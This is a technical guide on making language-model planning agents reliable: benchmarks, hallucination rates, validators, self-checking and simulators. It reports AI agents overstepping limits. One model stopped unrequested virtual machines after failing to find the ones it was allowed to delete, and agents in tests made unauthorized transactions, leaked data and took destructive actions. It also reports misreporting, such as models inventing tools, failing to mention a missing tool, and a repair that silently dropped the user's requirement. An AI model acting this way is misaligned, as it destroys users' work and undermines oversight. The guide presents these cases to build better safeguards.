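Easier tests no longer separate the best models well. The block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, involve at most five blocks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, solved an average of 97% of tasks unaided across four kinds of PlanBench task. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between the kinds, so its average would be a poor guide to how well it handles any one kind.

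All these tasks come with a complete and correct description of the actions. In the web shop, the agent has to know or guess that a backup will not fit on a full disk. A model that scores high on PDDL tasks can find a sequence of steps once it knows the rules, which makes it a promising proposer, but it may not be able to predict what an unfamiliar server will do.

### Hallucination rates in system cards

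Developers publish some hallucination rates in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models. The figures depend heavily on what the developer counts. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, which summarizes OpenAI's figures, reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. On short factual questions, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 hallucinated 52% of the time. These rates cover different versions, modes and questions for one model, and none of them predicts how often it would invent a server command.

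Factual error rates have fallen over several releases, with setbacks. By the same count of incorrect claims, GPT-5.1 Thinking (1.5%) was worse than its predecessor, and GPT-5.2 Thinking (0.8%) was better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and finds that larger models tend to be more factual than smaller ones. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest improvement at low reasoning settings.

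The last two comparisons use ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. This may make new models look more accurate than they are, because a new model that made just as many errors as the old one, but on different questions, would still do better on a collection of the old one's mistakes. No other company has these conversations, so a builder cannot compare the results with those of a rival model.

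OpenAI's tests of agents are more relevant to planning agents. In one set, OpenAI gave models ambiguous instructions in workplace applications with similar-looking resources, and counted outcomes such as unauthorized transactions, leaked data and destructive actions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. Adding a written policy on when to ask for approval helped Sol, the older model, far more than Astra, with rates of 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI designed these tasks to invite mistakes, so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

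Newer versions can also get worse in ways that headline scores don't measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on a broad index of model ability, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, but 极客公园 reports that developers who tried it found it unstable, poor at communicating and more prone to hallucination. These are early impressions rather than measurements, and another recent test of the same model had different results.

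### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions reliably. Its 544 questions cover 20 basic skills, such as counting mugs in a picture, doing simple arithmetic and following a formatting rule. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that developers had called unstable, scored highest. The score and the developers' reports could both be right, because answering a short question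 consistently is a different skill from working steadily on a long programming task.

The differences were much larger among smaller models. For 12 of the models, Kelly and colleagues report how often at least one try succeeded and how often the model succeeded consistently. The first figure ranged from 98.5% to 100%, and the second from 18.6% to 92.4%. A builder who picked a cheap predictor after seeing it answer each question correctly once would not know how inconsistent it might be.

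The families resemble a search, where the predictor receives many slightly different versions of one state. The rates do not carry over. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once, so the exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a serious concern for an agent that reads screenshots but a smaller one for an agent that receives six facts as text.

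### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models reason at length before they answer, having been rewarded in training for solving problems this way. Such reasoning seems to help greatly with finding plans. Corrêa and colleagues think it likely explains why GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. In Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures.

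But the same training may make a model act when it should hold back. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, then withheld that tool. In one test, the model had no tools and was asked, for example, the current time in a named village. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether the reply invented a tool or misused the one available.

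| Model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

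The second and third rows differ only in whether the training required a reasoning step, so Yin, Sha and colleagues link the increase most closely to reasoning. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better (its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for direct calls), and a model that has learned to use tools more successfully may use them more often. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised both rates, which counts against this alternative explanation.

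The evidence is weaker for larger models. With 296 requests per test, neither difference for Qwen3-32B is clearly larger than chance alone could produce. In the second test, the prompt for reasoning models also told them to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged unsuitable calls.

An instruction not to use tools outside the list hardly helped, lowering the first rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

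OpenAI's results suggest that reasoning does not inevitably cause the fault. In one of its tests, a task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Both models reason, so the difference must come from something else, probably their training.

A builder can run a similar test by removing a necessary command. If the web shop's agent has no way to restore a backup, it should report that it cannot finish the repair. The test is worth running separately for each job, with reasoning on and off, because reasoning may help the proposer, which has to find a sequence of steps, but only add cost for a predictor that fills in six facts. Reasoning also tends to make the remaining errors more alike, as Althoubi found, and this weakens any later vote.

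### The same failures in different models

Changing the model often changes how frequently an agent fails more than it changes the kinds of failure. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 logs by hand, 300 from each of three open models. The agents created files, extracted lines from long texts, analysed spreadsheets and queried databases. Four kinds of failure recurred across the models:

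- acting before looking, such as guessing the names of a database's columns instead of listing them
- replacing something missing with a plausible substitute
- using irrelevant data that happened to be available
- breaking down on longer tasks, with badly formed commands or endless repetition.

Size was a poor guide to reliability. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did only slightly better on some tasks than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable. Roig credits V3.1's later training, because its predecessor V3 has the same architecture but scored lower. Maverick, Granite and V3.1 all ran without extended reasoning. One person at the company behind the benchmark classified the failures, and others might classify them differently.

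The second kind of failure also occurs in stronger models, and it can destroy data. OpenAI describes a case from its own offices in which a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking and stopped the programs running on them. Unsaved work may have been lost. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but it took seriously unwanted actions more often in OpenAI's simulations of internal programming work, although the absolute rate remained low.

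### Mixing models

If different models make different mistakes, a planner could benefit from using several. Suppose the web shop's proposer suggests the right action 35% of the time on half of all incidents and never on the other half. Six samples from it include the right action on 46% of incidents. If a second model has the same 35% success rate but only on the incidents where the first always fails, three samples from each include the right action on 73%. If both models fail on the same half, the result stays at 46%.

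*SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) builds a tree-search planner on this idea. Several models take turns proposing actions and scoring states. The planner chooses which model to call using almost the same formula that Monte Carlo tree search uses to choose branches. A model gets priority if its past suggestions scored well or if the planner has rarely called it. After a failed attempt, one model writes a note on what went wrong, and all the models receive it.

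Zhu and colleagues found that mixing models increased the variety of proposed actions. They used three small open models to generate four actions at each point in the tree. On programming problems, all four actions were different more than 80% of the time with all three models, but less than 20% of the time with a single model. Accuracy rose along with variety. Raising the temperature or prompting for unusual answers had only a marginal effect.

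A version with three larger models completed 72% of tasks in a simulated shop, compared with 38% for LATS. The comparison is uneven because LATS used only GPT-4, while the mixture also included a newer DeepSeek model. On the Wikipedia questions, the planner received immediate, perfect feedback on whether an answer was right, so extra variety could do little harm. Without that feedback, a mixed proposer also produces more kinds of wrong plan that the evaluator might accept.

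SYMPHONY's scoring rule needs care as well. Each model gives a state a value and a confidence C between 0 and 1, and the planner multiplies the value by

1 + C · ln C + (1 − C) · ln(1 − C).

At C = 0.5, the value shrinks to 31% of its size. But the formula is symmetric, so a value keeps 80% whether the model is 95% or 5% confident in it. A builder who copies the design should use a rule that also discounts low-confidence values.

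The main objection to mixing models is that they often share errors, such as the wrong mathematics answers that most of Iyengar's judge models accepted and the package names that five recent models all invented. The planning results of Corrêa and colleagues are further evidence, though only indirect. Models from three developers all did badly in Rovers, where the best of them solved 16 tasks and one classical planner solved 34, but these totals do not show whether the models failed on the same tasks.

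A builder can measure the overlap between two models' errors. Suppose that on 200 test questions, model A gets 40 wrong and model B gets 30 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about six. If both fail on 20, a second opinion from B could correct at most half of A's errors. It also matters whether their wrong answers match, because two different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement.

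### Choosing, pinning and retesting

1. Shortlist three or four models from at least two developers. Public scores can rule out weak candidates, but they may measure the wrong thing. As The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out, mathematics makes up 41% of that well-known exam, which says almost nothing about customer service or project management.
2. Test each model on the agent's own tasks, one job at a time, with the prompt, temperature and reasoning setting that the planner will use. Published figures may come from other settings. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the safety tests use the lowest reasoning setting and the capability tests the highest.
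3. For each job, count right answers, refusals, errors that vary and errors that repeat, and note the cost. Include tasks in which a necessary command, file or server is missing.
4. Choose a model for each job, then run the complete planner, because good parts may still work badly together.
5. Pin the exact version and record it with the test results.
6. Repeat the tests before moving to a new version.

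Step 6 may need to be repeated often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates involving GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. Updates can also make a model slightly worse. Between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, accuracy on the short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

Few builders could detect a rise as small as 49% to 52%. For an 80% chance of noticing it, they would need about 4,350 questions per version, if each version gets a separate set. With 200 questions per version, the rise would have to be about 14 points for them to have the same chance. Giving both versions the same questions usually helps, because the builder can look at the questions where only one version fails.

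A new version also needs a new stress test, because prompts that cause unreliable outputs in one model may not do so in another. Any threshold for acting or abstaining needs to be recalibrated too.

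## Checking plans with something other than the model

An outside check tests a plan against something other than the model, such as written rules, a simulator or a copy of the system. Lower temperatures, repeated runs and better models still rely on a language model to assess its own plans. Outside checks make mistakes too, but they don't repeat the model's mistakes, so they can expose a false statement that the model makes in every run.

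The gain can be large. In the earlier example, an agent that drew 20 plans and relied on a model evaluator carried out a valid plan 33% of the time and an invalid one 67% of the time. With an error-free check, it would carry out a valid plan 88% of the time and never an invalid one. In the other 12% of cases, no plan would pass and the agent would do nothing.

### Blocking impossible commands

The easiest check is a list of the commands and objects that exist. Aghzal and colleagues note that builders often put such a list in the prompt, but the model can still output commands that aren't on it. To enforce the list, the program must either reject those commands or use a grammar, which blocks every token that could not continue a legal command. Either method stops the web shop's agent from switching to a standby server that doesn't exist.

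A fixed list of allowed commands still lets the agent run a real command at the wrong time, such as restoring the database when the disk is full. To block such commands, the list has to change with the state. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a language model writes a program that chooses an action for each state. If the action is not legal in that state, other code replaces it with a random legal one, and that code returns a plan only if it reaches the goal. Random replacements are harmless during planning, but on a live server the agent should reject the illegal command and ask the model for another.

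### One plan through a validator

A validator is a program that checks a plan step by step against a rule book. For each action, the rule book lists the preconditions that must hold before it and the effects that hold after it. VAL is a widely used validator for plans written in PDDL.

Suppose the web shop's proposer writes this plan: read the logs, roll back the update, restore the database, delete temporary files, start the service, and reconnect it.

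| Step | Command | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the logs | None | The cause is known |
| 2 | Roll back the update | The cause is known | The previous version is in place |
| 3 | Restore the database | The disk has free space | Rejected, because the disk is full |

The validator stops at step 3 and reports the missing precondition. If the proposer swaps steps 3 and 4, the new plan passes and all six facts are "yes". The check needs no calls to the model and takes almost no time.

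Suppose the service failed after accepting some orders but before writing them to the database, and these orders are among the temporary files. The repaired plan deletes them. None of the six facts mentions the orders, and the rule for deleting files lists only one effect, free disk space. The validator therefore passes the plan, as it would pass all six plans the rules allow. It can catch this fault only if somebody adds a seventh fact, that a copy of the waiting orders exists, and makes it a precondition for deleting the files.

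A rule book can also be wrong about the facts it does cover. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) calls a set of rules sound if every change it allows can happen in the real system, and complete if it allows every change that can happen there. If the web shop's rules left out the need for free disk space, they would be unsound, and the validator would pass plans that fail. If they required an unnecessary reboot before the service could start, they would be incomplete, and the validator would reject plans that work.

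As with a model evaluator, even a small gap in the checker's rules matters when most proposed plans are invalid. If one plan in ten is valid and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of the invalid ones, about 15% of the plans that pass will fail on the real system.

### Simulators, copies and people

A simulator calculates what a plan would do, so it can handle distances, times and quantities that are awkward to write as yes/no facts. It can also work inside a tree search. In a block-stacking example from *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026), the search discards an invalid move and ranks the valid ones by estimated cost. It accepts a plan only after an external simulator has run the whole sequence and confirmed that the right block is on top, so a bad estimate can waste time but can't make the search accept a failed plan.

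A trial on a copy of the system takes more work, because somebody has to build the copy, disconnect it from real customers and payments, and reset it after each trial. But it can reveal effects that nobody wrote down. On a copy of the web shop, deleting the temporary files would destroy the waiting orders, though the builder would notice only if the copy contained such orders and the test counted them afterwards.

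A person is usually the slowest check, but can notice that a requirement is missing. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) recommend asking people for help once per domain, to correct the rules, and once per problem, to clarify the goal. They advise against having a person guide every revision, because it takes too much time and the person may unknowingly steer the model to the right answer, making the model seem more capable than it is.

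### When the model checks itself

The alternative to an outside checker is to have the model check its own plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, block stacking with ordinary names, and block stacking with misleading names.

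The table shows the share of problems solved. Each method with a checker allowed up to 15 rounds.

| | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Outside check, reporting the first error | Outside check, fresh attempts without feedback | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
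| Block stacking, misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse, partly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and the program then moved on to worse attempts. GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans with misleading names. It was more accurate on ordinary block stacking, where it rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, and self-checking improved the result.

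Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results when they put every action's preconditions and effects in the prompt and told the model to check the plan one action at a time. Over repeated rounds of criticism and revision, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success at block stacking rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. A majority vote over five critiques brought Gemini close to the result it got with a real validator. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve at block stacking, and on harder delivery problems Gemini reached only 32.8%, up from 18.9%.

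Self-checking can work when a capable model has the rules and applies them step by step. But if the rules are already in a formal language, a validator program does the same check with less compute and without mistakes. Self-checking is more useful when the rules exist only as prose, such as a company's refund policy.

### Generate, test and revise

The simplest way to build an outside check into a planner is a loop. In LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues, the model writes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and can be language models. If a hard critic finds a fault, the program combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The planner returns a plan only when every hard critic has passed it.

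With VAL as the critic, this loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of delivery problems. When the problems used misleading names, it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a valid plan and an outside check can't supply one.

The hard critics are outside the model, but the model may produce some of their input. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the model can help draft the critics' rules and translate its plan into the format each critic reads. A person should therefore review the rules, and code should do the translation where possible. Otherwise a critic may approve a plan that differs from the one the agent carries out.

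The claim in the paper's title no longer holds up well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, without help, solved 245 of the 360 planning tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues. But it failed the other 115, and a developer needs a validator to tell which tasks it solved.

It is less clear how much the feedback should explain. In block-stacking tests by Stechly and colleagues, the success rate was 87% when the feedback identified the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong. This doesn't fit well with their conclusion that the details of the criticism matter little, which they drew because fresh attempts did about as well. A builder can start with fresh attempts, which need shorter prompts, and add explanations if they raise the success rate.

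### Having the model write the rules once

A planner can have the model write the rules as code before the search starts, instead of querying it throughout the search. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) argue that most planners built on language models are inefficient and give up soundness and completeness. In their method, the model writes a successor function, which returns every state that one action can lead to from a given state, and a goal test, which recognizes a finished task. An ordinary search program then uses these functions to look for a plan.

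For the web shop, the two functions would take a few dozen lines of code. The search would examine at most 64 states with ten commands each, or 640 combinations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The Monte Carlo tree search described earlier needs 140 to 350 model outputs for every plan.

In the original method, a person corrected the code together with the model, and the resulting planners solved every problem in the test sets. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025) replaced the person with unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and report wrong results. Their planners also solved every problem, with models of various sizes and few rounds of correction. For the web shop, a unit test could check that restoring the database on a full disk changes nothing.

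A separate program searches for the plan here, but it uses rules that the model wrote. If the model invents a rule and no test covers it, the mistake affects every later plan. But the mistake stays in one place, where a person can read it and fix it once.

Ordinary search can also show that a task is impossible, which a validator can't do because it checks one plan at a time. If the web shop had no backup, the search would run out of states without reaching the goal, and the agent could report that the task is impossible instead of trying more plans.

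### Three roles played by one model

*SPIRAL*, by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, uses three roles inside a Monte Carlo tree search. A "Planner" proposes an action, a "Simulator" predicts what the action would return, and a "Critic" scores it. One language model fills all three roles, so they correspond to the proposer, predictor and evaluator described earlier.

The reward for an action is

R = α · R_base + (1 − α) · ρ,

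where R_base is a basic test of whether the action is valid, ρ is the Critic's score, and α is 0.5. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an invalid action with a perfect score from the Critic gets 0.5, the same as a valid action that the Critic scores at zero. The validity test therefore influences the search but can't veto an action, as a validator would.

On a set of tasks that involve planning calls to everyday online services, SPIRAL reached 83.6% with Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 67.4% for LATS. With Qwen 2.5 72B, which did well with every method, the lead was only 99.7% to 96.5%. In a second set of tasks, removing the Simulator cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 97.4% to 69.5%.

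These results show that predicting an action's outcome can help a model plan, even if the same model makes the prediction, though not that the predictions are true. Zhang and colleagues describe the Simulator as "grounding" the search, but if the model wrongly predicts that a full disk can hold the backup, none of these three roles provides independent evidence against it. A builder could keep the design but replace the model's predictions with a real simulator where one exists.

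### 1,800 attempts against hidden rules

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues studied how agents fail. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as delivering packages, assigning hospital beds and balancing the load on servers. VAL, an outside checker, tested every action against a hidden PDDL description of the task. Ten of the tasks were impossible.

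The researchers tested four models with six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three agent designs that act step by step. The agents could look at the current state before acting, and an impossible action ended the attempt.

| | Complete plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Share of failures with an impossible action | 89% | 84% |
| Impossible tasks recognized | 22 of 240 attempts | 10 of 120 attempts |

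An agent acting step by step could have written a full plan and then carried it out, so the environment does not explain the lower success rate. The agents looked at the state before only 7% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to look when unsure.

Only 1.3% of the complete plans were malformed, a category that includes plans naming things that don't exist. Checking names against a fixed list would therefore have caught few of the errors, while a validator that checked preconditions would have caught most of them.

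Adding a critic did not help. The critic was the same model, given no new information, and it reviewed each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions still ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejection used up a step.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that stops impossible actions before they reach the system. They did not test whether agents would then recover, and they ran each setup only once per task. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old and don't use extended reasoning, so current models would probably solve more of the tasks.

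### A repair that dropped part of the request

A second October 2026 study shows how a plan can pass its checks without doing what the user asked. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues built a planner for cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software, such as trucks, drones and robot arms). A language model turns a written request into both a plan and a set of formal rules about order, timing and safety.

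The first check looks for contradictions between the plan and the model's own rules. In one example, two trucks drive to their destinations and an arm then unloads them. The model's first plan scheduled the driving and unloading at the same time, but its rules required the first truck to arrive before the arm began to unload it. The check works out which events must come before others and reports a contradiction only if a rule fails under every possible timing. If the order of events doesn't determine whether the rule holds, the check leaves the question open.

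Next, a separate tool uses models of the machines to search for movements that satisfy the plan and the rules. In the example, it found that the trucks would collide where their routes crossed. The language model then proposed a detour, but it made one route about 37 metres long, too long to drive at one metre per second in the 20 seconds allowed. Its next plan used two 20-metre routes and kept the trucks about seven metres apart.

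Dai and colleagues tested the planner on 28 requests, five times each. With GPT-5, the tool found workable movements in 91.4% of runs, but scripts and manual inspection showed that only 87.9% of runs met the original request. By these figures, about 4% of the plans that passed were wrong.

Detailed feedback helped here. When the planner reported only that an error had occurred, GPT-5's success rate fell to 63.6%, and the other two models' rates fell by 11 and 23 points. Removing the check for contradictions lowered GPT-5's rate by 14 points but the others' by only about 3, which could be due to chance.

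The repair process caused some failures. After the tool reported a collision, the language model sometimes made the trucks drive one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. The new plan was safe and workable, so the tool reported no problem. The machine models and the search were separate from the language model, but the language model had written both the plan and the formal version of the request, and could revise both.

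A planner can guard against this by keeping the user's requirements in a separate list that the repair loop can't change. A person should approve the formal version of that list before planning starts, and the program should check the final plan against it.

### Testing a simulator that a model wrote

Where no simulator exists, a language model can write one, but that simulator needs its own outside check. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs that imitate four Atari games, using records of earlier play and a file describing each game. To check a program, they started it and the real game from the same moment, held one action for 8 or 16 frames in both, and counted the prediction as correct only if the player ended at exactly the same point on the screen.

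In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the program correctly predicted the results of 48.7% of the actions that the planner chose, compared with 0.3% for an earlier system. The better predictions did not improve the outcome in this case. With the same planning model, both systems reached five of the game's eight subgoals, as did a language model that predicted the results directly and was right 2% of the time, and a planner that looked ahead in the real game.

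The link between accuracy and results was only slightly clearer across all four games. Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of prediction sources that differed in accuracy. The more accurate source led to a better result in 16 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse one in 12. One reason is that the written programs always predict the same outcome for a given situation, while some enemies in the real games move at random. Small errors in position also grow over several frames.

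The planner counted a subgoal as reached only when the real game confirmed it, a rule worth copying however good the simulator is. The web shop's agent should likewise change "the database is intact" to "yes" only after a test query on the real database confirms it, not because a simulator predicted it.

### Goals and tasks that are hard to check

A validator tests whether a plan reaches the formal goal, which may not be what the user wanted. If the shop's owner asks the agent to restore the service without losing orders, and the formal goal contains only the six facts, the validator will pass a plan that loses orders. A builder can test the goal by describing some bad outcomes, such as a running shop with yesterday's orders missing, and checking that the goal test rejects each one.

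Bohnet and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to assume a perfect checker exists for most planning tasks. Holiday trips and meetings, for example, are often easier to describe in ordinary language than in formal rules. Code can still check parts of such plans by adding up the cost of a trip, comparing the flight times and looking up whether the hotel exists, but it can't determine whether the traveller will enjoy the week.

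Kambhampati and colleagues compare such partial checks to NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can say at most that they have no objection from their own point of view. A plan can pass every partial check and still have a flaw that none of them covers. The agent should therefore record which requirements code has tested and which only a language model has assessed, so that the person approving the plan knows what to examine most closely.
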